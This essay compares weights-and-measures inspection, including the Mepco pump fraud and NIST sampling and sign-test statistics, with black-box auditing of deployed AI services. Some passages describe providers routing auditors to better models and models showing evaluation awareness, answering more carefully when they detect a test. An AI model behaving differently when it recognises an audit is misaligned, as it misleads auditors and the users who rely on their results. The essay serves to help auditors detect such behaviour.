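# Test Purchases and Inspection Sampling as a Template for Auditing Deployed AI

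## What field inspectors do, and why AI auditors look to them

Weights-and-measures inspection is a public service that checks whether buyers get the quantity a seller states and pay the stated price. In the United States, state and county officials do most of this work. They test petrol pumps, shop scales, taxi meters and supermarket tills, and they can shut down a pump or fine its owner. An inspector sees a tiny share of a business's transactions, and the business has a stake in the results. Outside auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in much the same position, so the inspectors' methods interest them.

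A fraud at petrol stations around Los Angeles shows how an inspection can go wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* reported in November 1998 that someone appeared to have altered the circuit boards in pumps at stations that the Mepco Oil Company owned or managed. The pumps dispensed less petrol than they displayed, but delivered the full amount at one, five or ten gallons, the quantities county inspectors routinely drew to test them.

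The scheme covered 140 pump meters at twelve stations in four counties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering*. Officials estimated the loss at about $1 million over roughly a year, or about $1 per customer. That works out to roughly a million short sales, or about 7,000 a year for each altered meter. Neighbouring Ventura County, which had no Mepco case, tested each of its pumps at least once a year.

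Tips from motorists led undercover inspectors to pump nonstandard amounts of fuel, and they found that the pumps delivered less than they showed. Prosecutors charged four people, including Mepco managers and a pump technician. In a separate civil suit, the company and its president agreed to pay $640,000 for penalties, investigative costs and training future inspectors, without admitting liability. A station owner and his brother pleaded guilty to felony conspiracy in 1999, according to *A measure of good news?* (2012), on the website of Zev Yaroslavsky, then a Los Angeles County supervisor.

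The odd amounts also showed that the shortage was unlikely to be accidental. A worn meter may run short at every quantity, or only when the petrol flows fast, but it does not become accurate at exactly one, five and ten gallons. The inspectors exposed this pattern by changing the amount they bought, which was the one feature that marked a purchase as a test. The Los Angeles Times did its own survey that October. Its reporters borrowed a certified measure, visited 15 stations in Ventura County and found no tampering, but they drew one gallon at each station, an amount that the Mepco pumps also delivered correctly. Their result was therefore almost no evidence against a copy of the Mepco scheme, though it was good evidence against ordinary inaccuracy.

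### The forms of inspection

In an announced inspection, such as the standard pump test, the inspected party knows it is being inspected. NIST's *How Do You Measure Fuel at the Gas Pump?* explains that officials draw five gallons into a prover, a certified measuring vessel, and compare the volume with the pump's display. (NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes handbooks for inspectors and trains them, but does not regulate petrol stations itself.) In Los Angeles County, the inspector arrives in a truck that carries four provers. The county's tolerance, the largest error a pump can have and still pass, was 6 cubic inches in 2012, or about half of one per cent of five gallons.

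Inspectors who announce themselves can examine a pump more thoroughly. Minnesota Weights and Measures (2021) says that, besides running the five-gallon test, its inspectors check whether the calibration seal is intact, whether anyone has fitted a card skimmer, and how the pump performs at both fast and slow delivery. Someone posing as a motorist could do little of this without being found out. But an announced inspection cannot show how the pump behaves when no inspector is there, and the Mepco boards exploited this limitation.

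Price verification means checking that the price charged at the till matches the advertised or marked price. NIST's *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026) provides for both open and undercover inspections. For a routine visit, it recommends that inspectors first contact the store's management, identify themselves and invite staff to take part. A store employee may operate the scanner. Inspectors then define an inspection lot, which is the group of items in the store's public areas that the result will cover, and draw a sample from it.

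When inspectors following that procedure take items to a till, they arrange for the store to set the register so that the items stay out of its sales records. The definition of "price charged" therefore includes prices from a device in a "training or inspection mode". The reason is harmless bookkeeping, but the setting matters to anyone who audits software because it lets the register's software distinguish an inspection from a real sale. The inspector has to trust that the register uses the same prices for both.

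A test purchase removes that dependence. The inspector completes a real transaction before revealing that they are an inspector. Under the NIST procedure, the inspector selects 10 to 50 items, or one or a few when following up a complaint, and takes them through the checkout without alerting the clerk. If the clerk asks the price of an item, the inspector offers no help. The inspector tells the management only after paying and comparing the receipt with the marked prices. NIST reserves the method for complaints, for checking that a store has corrected an earlier error, and for prices that clerks key in by hand. An inspector with a hand-held scanner learns whether the store's price database matches its shelf prices. A test purchase also checks the work of the clerk, who may mistype a code or overlook a discount that the database does not contain, but it does not let the inspector examine the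 store's systems directly.

Inspectors were making covert checks of this sort by 1920. Hockert's *Address to the National Conference on Weights and Measures* (2015) cites the record of that year's meeting, which shows that Connecticut had inspected petrol pumps under cover. In 156 inspections, inspectors found pumps within tolerance 80 times, pumps that delivered up to a quart too little in five gallons 50 times, and pumps that delivered too much only four times. The state convicted twenty dealers. Los Angeles County has also sent inspectors out both in uniform and under cover, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

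Mystery shopping is a planned series of test purchases or enquiries by people who pose as ordinary customers and score each visit on a fixed form. Companies commission it to study their own service, and regulators use it on banks and insurers. ESOMAR's *Mystery Shopping Studies* (2005), a guideline from the international association of market researchers, explains that the visits are secret because people who know they are being studied may behave atypically, which would make the findings invalid. It also requires a company to warn its own staff that a study will take place at some time in a coming period, so staff may know about the programme as long as they cannot identify the visit.

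Mystery shopping can show whether different kinds of customer get different treatment, which a single test purchase cannot. CGAP, a research body that promotes financial services for poor people, advises regulators to send in shoppers with different incomes, needs and levels of financial knowledge and to compare what staff offer each of them. It warns that the results are not statistically representative, and advises regulators against using their own employees, who may be too familiar or too knowledgeable to pass as real consumers. Similarly, an AI auditor whose questions read like an exam may not pass as a real user.

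### How people reach a deployed AI system

The provider is the company that operates an AI system. With most leading commercial systems, the model (the trained program that produces the answers) stays on computers the provider controls, and users send it text over the internet. Most people type into an app or website, usually after signing in to an account. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each API request includes a key that ties it to a paying account.

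The app and the API can behave differently even when they use the same model. Before an app passes a user's question to the model, it typically adds standing instructions from the provider, the earlier part of the conversation, and sometimes notes it has stored about the user or results from a web search. A bare API request contains few of these. An auditor who sends ten thousand questions through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate may therefore be testing a setup that few members of the public use.

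Asking the same question repeatedly through a single route can also produce different answers. A language model builds its reply in small pieces of text. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the system usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One early draw can change the rest of the reply. Providers also update their models, try out new versions on a fraction of their users, and direct requests to larger or smaller models depending on the subscription, the difficulty of the question or the load on their machines. A user's country, age and saved preferences can also affect the answer.

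Most outside auditors can only carry out a black-box audit, in which they see the system's inputs and outputs but not its code or internal workings. They cannot check a seal or take out a circuit board. The provider, meanwhile, can see their account, payment method and network address, as well as the volume, timing and full text of their requests.

AI auditors also lack a prover, the calibrated container that inspectors use to check how much fuel a pump delivers. A gallon is 231 cubic inches for every buyer, so an inspector can detect a shortage from one delivery. Many questions people ask an AI system have no such standard, so an auditor who wants to know whether users get what auditors get needs some record of what users received.

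### Four explanations of a difference

Suppose an auditor has such a record, and the system refused fewer reasonable requests or made fewer mistakes for the auditor than for users. That difference could have four causes.

A difference between an auditor's results and a user's may be chance. If a system answers a certain question correctly 80 per cent of the time, whoever asks, and an auditor and a user each ask it ten times, they will get the same number of correct answers less than a quarter of the time. Their totals will differ by two or more about four times out of ten. Pumps that haven't been rigged vary too. In the Ventura County survey, eight of the 15 pumps gave exactly a gallon, four gave slightly less and three slightly more.

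The cause may instead be real but innocent, a technical fault or commercial choice unrelated to the audit. Inspectors mostly find causes of this kind. The most common pump faults in Los Angeles County are "jump" and "creep", in which the meter starts before the petrol flows or runs on after it stops, usually because of a faulty hose or nozzle. Both faults charge customers for petrol they don't receive, so an error that always favours the seller need not be fraud. The county's acting commissioner told the Christian Science Monitor that supermarkets seldom overcharge on purpose; someone forgets to enter the sale price. The head of its inspection programme told the Los Angeles Business Journal that most violations came from negligence, and that there had been no clear-cut case of deliberate fraud since Mepco. The equivalent for an AI system would be an auditor testing the API while users are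 on the app, or an auditor with a paid account while users are on a free plan that runs a smaller model. Those users may still have good reason to complain, but they have not uncovered a deception.

The AI counterpart of the Mepco case is a provider that gives auditors special treatment. A company could identify auditors by their accounts or network addresses and direct them to a better model or a stricter safety filter. It could also prepare the system for the questions auditors usually ask, without identifying anyone. The Mepco boards worked in this second way, since they responded to the quantity of fuel pumped and could not detect who was pumping it. The deputy district attorney on the case thought it quite possible that nobody working at the stations knew about the short measure, so sincere denials from an AI company's staff would prove little. Volkswagen later designed diesel cars around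 the inspector's test too.

The remaining possibility is that the model itself detects the test, which a petrol pump cannot do. A model may infer from the wording or setting of a request that it is probably a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and then answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. This can happen without anyone at the provider intending it or knowing about it. The closest comparison is a shop clerk who becomes attentive after spotting a mystery shopper, but the same model serves every customer, so this behaviour would affect all of them.

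Special treatment by the provider and recognition by the model are both audit-dependent behaviour, because the difference arises when the company or the system recognises an auditor or a test. Differences due to chance or innocent causes are not audit-dependent. An auditor who confuses the categories will either accuse an honest company of fraud or pass a dishonest one. It also matters which audit-dependent explanation is correct, because a provider that rigs its answers has deceived the public, while a provider whose model picked up the habit in training may have been deceived too.

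User complaints can help an auditor decide where to look, but they cannot establish which explanation is right. Los Angeles County received about 500 complaints about pumps in a normal year and far more whenever prices rose. One of its inspectors said he had followed up hundreds from motorists who believed they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold, and that these complaints were "almost never valid". Yet similar tips exposed Mepco once inspectors had a way of buying petrol that the circuit boards did not detect as a test. An AI auditor who has only questions and answers to work with needs to know which of the inspectors' methods can still distinguish between chance, innocent causes, special treatment and the model detecting the test.

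## How many items to check, and what a pass means

To account for chance, inspectors decide before they start how many items to check and how many errors a store can have and still pass. The price-verification procedure in NIST's Handbook 130 requires 98 per cent accuracy on the sample. A supermarket passes a check of 100 items with two wrong prices and fails with three. Overcharges and undercharges both count towards the result, although only overcharges can lead to a fine.

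Some wrong prices do not count as errors. NIST excludes an undercharge if the store can show that it was deliberate, for instance because staff lowered the price in the computer before changing the shelf label. It also excludes a misprinted advertisement if the store has put a correction notice next to the item, and a label that has obviously fallen off. With only two errors allowed, one disputed item can decide the result, so inspectors need these rules before they start counting. An AI auditor should likewise decide beforehand whether, for example, a correct answer that cites a nonexistent source counts as a failure.

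### Choosing the items

In what NIST calls randomized collection, every item in an area of the store has an equal chance of selection. The inspector divides the sample among the areas, so a sample of 100 in a food store with 30 areas means three items from each area and one extra from ten of them. Within an area, the inspector counts along a shelf, takes the fifth, tenth or fifteenth item, moves up or down a shelf and counts again. Inspectors start in a different place on each visit and do not look for obvious mistakes. Counting along shelves stops inspectors from picking items by eye, but it is not strictly random, because anyone who knew the starting point and the interval could work out the rest of the selection.

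Stratified collection concentrates on groups of goods where the inspector expects errors. In NIST's example for a large food store, half of the first 50 items are regular-priced, and the other half come from groups such as advertised specials, end-of-aisle displays and goods priced by delivery drivers. The method suits complaint investigations, repeat visits and stores that have just installed scanners. An inspector can also draw the whole sample from the advertised specials, but the specials are then the inspection lot, so the result does not apply to the rest of the store.

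Officials disagree about combining the two methods in one visit. If the first 50 items produce two errors in the same group of goods, NIST tells the inspector to include more of that group in the next 50. Wisconsin DATCP's *Stratified Sample Collection* (2002), guidance for field staff at the state's consumer protection department, advises against switching to stratified sampling partway through an initial inspection. Wisconsin's advice is statistically better, because an inspector who checks more of the group that had errors is more likely to find another than one who draws 50 new items from the whole store. The store's chance of passing would then depend on a choice the inspector makes after seeing the first results.

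### The chance of passing

NIST offers two plans for all but small stores. In the one-stage plan, the inspector checks 100 items and passes the store if at most two are wrong. In the two-stage plan, the inspector first checks 50 items, passing the store if at most one is wrong and failing it if three or more are. If exactly two are wrong, the inspector checks another 50 items and passes the store only if all of them are right.

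The binomial formula gives the chance of passing. If a fraction p of the store's prices is wrong, and each item checked is an independent draw, the chance of finding exactly k errors among n items is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take a store where exactly 2 per cent of prices are wrong. The chance of no errors in 100 items is 0.98^100, or 13.3 per cent. The chance of one error is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99, or 27.1 per cent, and the chance of two is 4,950 × 0.02² × 0.98^98, or 27.3 per cent. These add up to about 68 per cent, so a store that just meets the standard fails nearly one inspection in three.

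The same store is more likely to pass under the two-stage plan. It has a 73.6 per cent chance of passing on the first 50 items and an 18.6 per cent chance of showing exactly two errors. With two errors, it still passes if the next 50 items are all correct, which happens 36.4 per cent of the time. This adds 6.8 percentage points and brings its overall chance of passing to about 80 per cent. Small stores, typically those with three or fewer tills, have their own two-stage plan. They pass if the first 25 items are all correct, or if there is one error and the next 25 are all correct.

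| True error rate | One stage, 100 items | Two stages, 50 + 50 | Small store, 25 + 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| 2% | 68% | 80% | 79% |
| 3% | 42% | 61% | 64% |
| 5% | 12% | 30% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3% | 9% |

The two-stage plan is more lenient because a store with one error in the first 50 items passes without a check of the next 50, which might have contained two more errors. But it saves time. At a true error rate of 2 per cent, the inspector checks an average of 59 items instead of 100.

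Inspectors use the term "consumer's risk" for the chance that a bad store passes. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *7 CFR Part 43* sets this risk at a nominal 10 per cent for its own sampling plans. A store has a 10 per cent chance of passing NIST's one-stage plan when 5.2 per cent of its prices are wrong, and the same chance of passing the two-stage plan when 7.6 per cent are wrong. One visit therefore reliably catches only stores well outside the 2 per cent tolerance.

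Larger samples help inspectors catch bad stores but not judge borderline ones. An inspector who checked 300 items and allowed six errors would pass the store with a 5 per cent error rate less than once in a hundred visits. The store at exactly 2 per cent would still fail about four times in ten, because its true error rate equals the tolerance.

Repeated visits distinguish the two stores better. If a store's errors do not lean towards overcharging, its first failure brings a notice and more frequent inspections, a second brings a warning, and only a third calls for stronger action. Under the one-stage plan, the 5 per cent store would fail three visits in a row about 69 per cent of the time, and the 2 per cent store about 3 per cent of the time. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an international standard for accepting or rejecting goods by sample, describes a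 similar aim. Producers who know that a poor lot may be rejected have a reason to keep their average quality up, even though the occasional poor lot gets through.

### Why a pass is not a measurement

NIST warns inspectors not to use its routine sample sizes to estimate the overall accuracy of a store's prices, mainly because the samples are too small. Two errors in 100 items give an estimated error rate of 2 per cent, but the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. A store that passes with one error in 50 items could have a true rate above 10 per cent. A newspaper ranking of local supermarkets based on such results would mostly reflect chance.

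A stratified sample can also give a misleading overall error rate. Suppose sale items make up a tenth of a store's stock and 8 per cent of them carry the wrong price, compared with 1 per cent of everything else. The store's overall error rate is 1.7 per cent, within the tolerance. An inspector who takes half the sample from sale items should expect to find 4.5 per cent wrong. Sampling this way helps to find and fix errors, but it overstates the error rate a typical shopper would meet.

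Errors also cluster, because one forgotten price update can affect a whole department. In a department store with 20 departments, NIST lets an inspector check five items from every department or 20 items from each of five. Suppose half the prices are wrong in two departments of average size and all other prices are right, so that 5 per cent of the store's prices are wrong. An inspector who checks five items from every department will pass the store about 5 per cent of the time. One who picks five departments at random will miss both bad ones, and pass the store, about 55 per cent of the time. Both inspectors check 100 items, but the second gets less evidence about the store as a whole because prices in the same department tend to be right or wrong together.

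### Packages: an average and a limit

Unlike a price, which is either right or wrong, a package can be short by a little or a lot, so inspectors measure the size of each error. NIST's *General Information* (2026), the opening chapter of its Handbook 133, requires the average content of the packages in a lot to at least equal the labelled amount. Individual packages also must not fall short by more than a fixed limit, the maximum allowable variation, even if others in the lot are overfull. For a package labelled one pound (454 g), the limit is 19.9 g, according to NIST's *Appendix A. Tables* (2026).

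Under NIST's *Test Procedures for Packages Labeled by Weight* (2026), the official defines the lot, such as all the one-pound cans of one brand of peach halves, and can act only against packages in that lot. The official counts the packages in the lot, or estimates the number to within 5 per cent, and uses random numbers to choose the sample. The sample is 12 packages for a lot of 12 to 250, 24 for a lot of 251 to 3,200, and 48 for anything larger. No package may exceed the individual limit in a sample of 12 or 24, but one may in a sample of 48.

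Even if a packer fills a lot exactly to the label on average, about half of all samples from it will average slightly below the labeled amount. The official therefore allows for sampling error. The allowance is the sample's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the package errors spread around their average) multiplied by a correction factor, which is 0.635 for 12 packages, 0.422 for 24 and 0.290 for 48.

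Suppose an official weighs 12 one-pound packages and finds these errors in grams: −6, +3, −4, −9, +2, −1, −7, +5, −3, −8, 0 and −2.

1. The worst package is 9 g short, so none exceeds the 19.9 g limit.
2. The errors add up to −30 g, an average of −2.5 g.
3. The squared distances from that average add up to 223. Dividing by 11, one less than the number of packages, gives 20.3, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 4.5 g.
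4. The allowance is 4.5 × 0.635, or about 2.9 g.

The average shortage of 2.5 g is smaller than the allowance, so the lot passes. If the official had weighed 24 packages and found the same average and spread, the allowance would have been 1.9 g and the lot would have failed.

The formula also allows careless packers a larger average shortage. If the errors had the same average but twice the spread, the allowance would double to 5.7 g. The limit on individual packages restrains this, as a specimen report for peeled shrimp in NIST's *Handbook 133* (2026) shows. It lists six one-pound packages with an average shortage of about 0.017 lb, within the 0.034 lb allowed for a sample that size. But one package is 0.070 lb short, over the individual limit of 0.044 lb. The lot fails for that reason alone, although the official puts the total loss to customers at 67 cents.

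The correction factors protect packers more than the current handbook suggests. NIST now states that a lot whose average meets the label has a 95 per cent chance of passing, but the factors match the 97.5 per cent given in the 2017 edition, NIST's *Checking the Net Contents of Packaged Goods* (2016). For 12 packages, the factor is 2.201 divided by the square root of 12, where 2.201 is the value that leaves 2.5 per cent in one tail of the relevant t distribution. In federally inspected meat and poultry plants, officials make no such allowance and fail any lot whose average is below the label, so a lot filled exactly to the label has only about an even chance of passing. The choice between the two rules decides whether the packer or the shopper bears the risk of an unlucky sample.

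NIST also lets inspectors make quick checks with smaller or non-random samples to cover more products. They cannot take enforcement action on the results. If a quick check suggests a problem, they have to apply the full plan. Someone who tries hand-picked prompts on an AI system until something goes wrong is making a similar quick check. It can prove that a fault exists, but it is a poor guide to how often users encounter it.

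### Ruling out rare failures in an AI system

When a failure is common, an AI auditor can use samples about as small as a price inspector's. If a system wrongly refuses 5 per cent of reasonable requests, an auditor who tests 59 randomly chosen reasonable requests has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal. But some AI failures, such as telling a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, would be unacceptable at a far lower rate than wrong supermarket prices.

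Suppose an auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time, so sets

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a hundred clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

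The 3/n bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. If the rate were above 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who finds one would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher.

Reviewers also have to judge all those answers. If they overlook one failure in five, the auditor needs 37,500 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000. If they wrongly mark one good answer in a thousand as a failure, they will raise about 30 false alarms, and someone will have to recheck each one.

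Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. At that rate, a service that answers ten million questions a day would produce a thousand failures, which would barely change its average score. Handbook 133 is a sensible model. An auditor can report the average quality of the answers and, separately, apply a strict limit to answers so bad that good ones do not make up for them.

### Defining the lot for an AI service

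The rule of three bounds the failure rate in a lot, but an AI auditor has trouble defining the lot. For a package inspector, it is a countable set of identically labelled goods, all on hand at once. An AI service has no such stock, because users can type anything and each answer is generated only when someone asks for it.

The nearest equivalent is the service's traffic, for example every request that users in one country sent through the free app in a particular week. The provider can draw a random sample from its records. An outside auditor usually cannot, and has to build a substitute, perhaps from questions that volunteers share or experts write. The result then applies to questions like those in the substitute. The rule of three does not show how far it extends to other questions, which is a matter of judgement.

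A sample that mirrors the traffic can also miss the failures that matter most. Suppose one request in a thousand is about the dose of a medicine, and the system gets a tenth of those wrong. A random sample of 30,000 requests would contain about 30 dosing questions and three failures, and one time in twenty it would contain no failures. An auditor who sent 100 dosing questions would expect about ten failures. This is the argument for stratified collection, but as in a supermarket, the result applies only to the category sampled, which here is dosing questions.

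Model updates reduce the number of trials that are evidence about any one version. If the provider replaces the model halfway through 30,000 clean trials, only 15,000 of them are evidence about the new model. Those rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, whereas all 30,000 would have ruled out 1 in 10,000. If the provider is trying out an experimental version on one user in twenty, and the auditor's accounts receive it in the same proportion, only 1,500 of the trials test that version, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500.

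Retail inspectors face a mild form of this problem when a shelf holds packages from several production runs. NIST tells them to record the production codes, so that anyone can trace a shortage to its source, but does not require them to sort the packages. For each answer, AI auditors can likewise record the time, the account, the route and any model name the provider displays. This record is less reliable than a production code, since a provider may change the system without changing the name.

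The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and repeated queries to an AI system are often far from independent. An auditor might reach 30,000 trials by sending 300 prompts 100 times each. If the system always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt, the repeats add nothing, and the auditor has only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 in 100.

Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians roughly correct for clustered data by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 trials count as only about 600 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 200. Rewording a prompt may not help much if the system treats the versions alike. NIST's rule for avoiding the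 same mistake in shops is to take no more than one of any item from a display.

Trials run close together in time can also be related. If the service's web search fails for an afternoon, every answer that relies on it may be worse, and an auditor who sent all the requests that afternoon would get a misleadingly bad result. Spreading the requests over several weeks avoids this, but makes it more likely that the provider will update the model before the audit ends.

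An auditor cannot remove all these problems, but can define the lot precisely enough for readers to see what the result covers. For example, the auditor might define it as "English-language questions about medicine doses, drawn at random from a list of 40,000 patient questions, each sent once through the free app from new accounts between 1 and 7 March." If 30,000 such questions produce no failures, the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to that lot. It does not cover someone using a paid account in April.

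How the auditor asks also helps define the lot. Even 30,000 clean five-gallon draws from the Mepco pumps would have put a bound on the failure rate for five-gallon draws only.

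## Telling random error from a one-sided pattern

Inspectors look at whom each error favours as well as how many errors a sample contains, because the count alone does not show whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors favour neither side over many trials, so a shop whose mistakes are random should undercharge about as often as it overcharges. Systematic errors lean in one direction or cluster in one place, whether or not anyone intends them.

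### The overcharge ratio

NIST's price-verification procedure compares the number of overcharges with the number of undercharges. In a large sample, overcharges should not exceed undercharges, and a ratio of 2 to 1 or 3 to 1 may mean something is wrong with how the shop sets its prices. Inspectors apply this test only once they have at least 10 errors, from one very large sample or several visits combined. They round the ratio down, so six overcharges and four undercharges (1.5 to 1) count as 1 to 1.

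A shop can pass on accuracy and still have a bad ratio of overcharges to undercharges. In NIST's example, an inspector checks 1,000 items and finds 10 wrong prices, so the shop is 99 per cent accurate. If nine of the 10 are overcharges, NIST still considers the shop to have poor pricing practices "or other problems".

Ten errors can take years to collect. If 2 per cent of a shop's prices are wrong, an inspector who checks 100 items per visit will find about two errors each time, and so needs about five visits to find ten. NIST's normal schedule is one or two visits a year.

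A sign test shows how much a given ratio proves. It ignores the size of the errors and treats each one as a coin toss, equally likely to favour the shop or the customer. The chance of at least k overcharges among n errors is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

If an honest shop's errors are equally likely to be overcharges or undercharges, the chance of at least nine overcharges in 10 errors is (10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 1 per cent. The chance of at least eight in 12, which NIST uses as its example of a 2 to 1 ratio, is (495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, or about 19 per cent.

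| Overcharges | Undercharges | Ratio by NIST's method | Chance of at least this many overcharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 38% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 | 19% |
| 9 | 3 | 3 to 1 | 7% |
| 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 | 5% |
| 40 | 20 | 2 to 1 | 0.7% |

A 2 to 1 ratio of overcharges to undercharges is weak evidence of a one-sided pattern when there are 12 errors and strong evidence when there are 60. Rounding the ratio down to a whole number makes it even less reliable. A shop with 39 overcharges and 20 undercharges then counts as 1 to 1, although chance would produce a result this lopsided only about once in a hundred times.

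Even nine overcharges in 10 errors should be interpreted with caution. Among 1,000 honest shops with 10 errors each, about 11 would show at least nine overcharges. A shop where two-thirds of all errors are overcharges would reach nine only about 10 per cent of the time, so the test misses most shops with a moderate bias. The inspector also has to decide in advance when to count, because someone who keeps adding visits until the ratio looks bad will accuse honest shops more often than the table suggests.

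The ratio of overcharges to undercharges is a clue to the cause of the errors, but NIST bases fines on overcharges alone because those are the errors that cost customers money. If an inspector checks 100 items at one shop and finds three overcharges and two undercharges, the overcharge rate is 3 per cent and NIST recommends stronger action, which can include a fine. If the same check at another shop finds two overcharges and three undercharges, the total error rate is the same 5 per cent, and the sign test could not distinguish the two shops. NIST nevertheless recommends only a milder step for the second shop, such as a warning.

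### Pumps that all run short

NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026), a model code for commercial weighing and measuring devices, applies a similar idea to the maintenance of pumps and scales. It requires businesses to keep their equipment in proper working order. A business fails to do so if the devices at one site are "predominantly" in error in its favour. Inspectors can apply the rule to all the equipment at the site or to one type.

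Without this rule, a station could set every pump 5 cubic inches short on a five-gallon draw and pass each test, since the tolerance is 6. A station selling a million gallons a year would charge customers for about 4,300 gallons they never received. NIST's *Fundamental Considerations Associated with the Enforcement of Handbook 44 Codes* (2025) explains that tolerances exist because no machine is free of error and tighter limits would make equipment too expensive. Owners should not exploit them by deliberately setting a device near the limit. Handbook 44 also requires anyone who adjusts a device to bring its error as close to zero as practicable.

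The handbook does not set a numerical threshold for "predominantly", but Illinois does. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Maintenance of Equipment* (2008), a site breaks the rule if most of its devices err in the business's favour and the average error of all its devices favours the business by more than half the maintenance tolerance (the error limit for equipment already in use). It also breaks the rule if the average error for any one product or grade of fuel exceeds half the tolerance.

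Suppose a station has eight pumps. On a five-gallon draw, four are 5 cubic inches short, two are 4 short and two deliver 1 too much. Each pump passes on its own because its error is within the tolerance of 6 cubic inches. But the station fails because six of the eight pumps deliver too little and the average shortage across all eight is 3.25 cubic inches, more than half the tolerance.

Most of the evidence here comes from the average shortage. By a sign test, random error alone would make at least six of eight pumps run short 14 per cent of the time. If random errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 3 cubic inches, the average shortage of eight pumps will exceed 3 cubic inches only about once in 400 times. The rule for a single grade is riskier for an honest owner, because with only two premium pumps that chance rises to about 8 per cent.

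### Where honest errors fall

For *Price Check II* (1998), a joint study by NIST and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, inspectors checked 107,096 items in 1,033 shops and found 1,825 overcharges and 1,769 undercharges. This nearly even split looks like random error, though inspectors' records show that ordinary errors do not always split evenly.

That balance came from opposite patterns in sale and regular-priced items. Inspectors found 1,008 overcharges and 566 undercharges on sale items, and 691 overcharges and 1,100 undercharges on regular-priced items. With this many errors, chance is not a plausible explanation for either imbalance.

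Forgotten updates can cause both overcharges and undercharges. If staff put up a sale sign but forget to change the price in the computer, the till charges more than the sign says. If they take the sign down after the sale but leave the sale price in the computer, the till charges less than the regular price. Computer prices accounted for about a third of the overcharges on sale items, and faulty signs for nearly as many.

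An inspector who checks only sale items should therefore not expect an even split between overcharges and undercharges. In the 1998 data, 64 per cent of errors on sale items were overcharges. If that is the normal rate, the chance of at least nine overcharges in 10 errors is about 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under an even split. The 64 per cent figure is a rough benchmark, because the states chose which shops to inspect and some of those shops may have been cheating.

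In more recent figures from Wisconsin, errors favoured the customer more often than the seller. DATCP's *Annual Statistics* for 2025 covers 33,436 price checks, of which 1.3 per cent found an overcharge and 3.3 per cent an undercharge. Of 33,809 pump tests, 0.4 per cent found an error against the motorist and 1.1 per cent an error against the station. According to DATCP, the pumps it tested in 2024 dispensed an average of 0.19 tablespoons too much per gallon, which is less than 0.1 per cent.

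Georgia's pumps showed a similar pattern in *Pay at the pump*, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution review of almost 320,000 inspections from 2010 to about 2014. Inspectors recorded 4,277 pumps that delivered too much and 2,168 that delivered too little. But they locked pumps another 8,344 times, which Georgia does when a pump is off by more than 13 cubic inches on five gallons or when the fuel is contaminated. The newspaper doesn't report the direction of error for those cases or for 7,605 unclassified failures, so most of the largest errors may have been short deliveries.

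Errors can favour customers for innocent reasons. Worn meter parts can let fuel through uncounted, and shops that fear fines may take more care to avoid overcharges. Whatever the reason, a Wisconsin shop with five overcharges and five undercharges satisfies NIST's ratio even though overcharges make up a larger share of its errors than they do statewide.

### Neglect or intent

When pricing errors strongly favour the shop, chance alone can't explain them, but neglect can, even if nobody overcharges on purpose. Suppose two overcharges and two undercharges arise in a shop each week. The manager checks a report of items that sell at a loss, so undercharges last only a week. Nobody looks for overcharges, so they last four weeks. On an average day the shop has eight overcharges and two undercharges on its shelves, although it makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

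Selective correction can also work the other way. Customers who notice an overcharge complain, and staff fix it, but few people report an undercharge. Whether the remaining errors favor the shop or its customers then depends on who looks for errors and how quickly the shop responds.

Neglect and cheating can produce such similar shares of overcharges that an inspector cannot tell them apart by counting errors. Suppose 80 per cent of a neglectful shop's errors are overcharges, compared with 95 per cent of a cheating shop's. The neglectful shop would show at least nine overcharges in 10 errors about 38 per cent of the time, and the cheating shop about 91 per cent, which is only 2.4 times as often. If one in 20 such shops cheats, finding at least nine overcharges in 10 errors raises the probability of cheating from 5 per cent to about 11 per cent.

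Inspectors therefore need to know what caused each error. NIST recommends that they work with the shop to find out and record the cause in their report. If one late price update produced all nine overcharges, the shop made one mistake, and the sign test's figure of 1 per cent no longer applies because the errors were not independent. Nine overcharges with nine separate causes would be harder to attribute to chance, though a shop that never checks its sale prices could still produce them.

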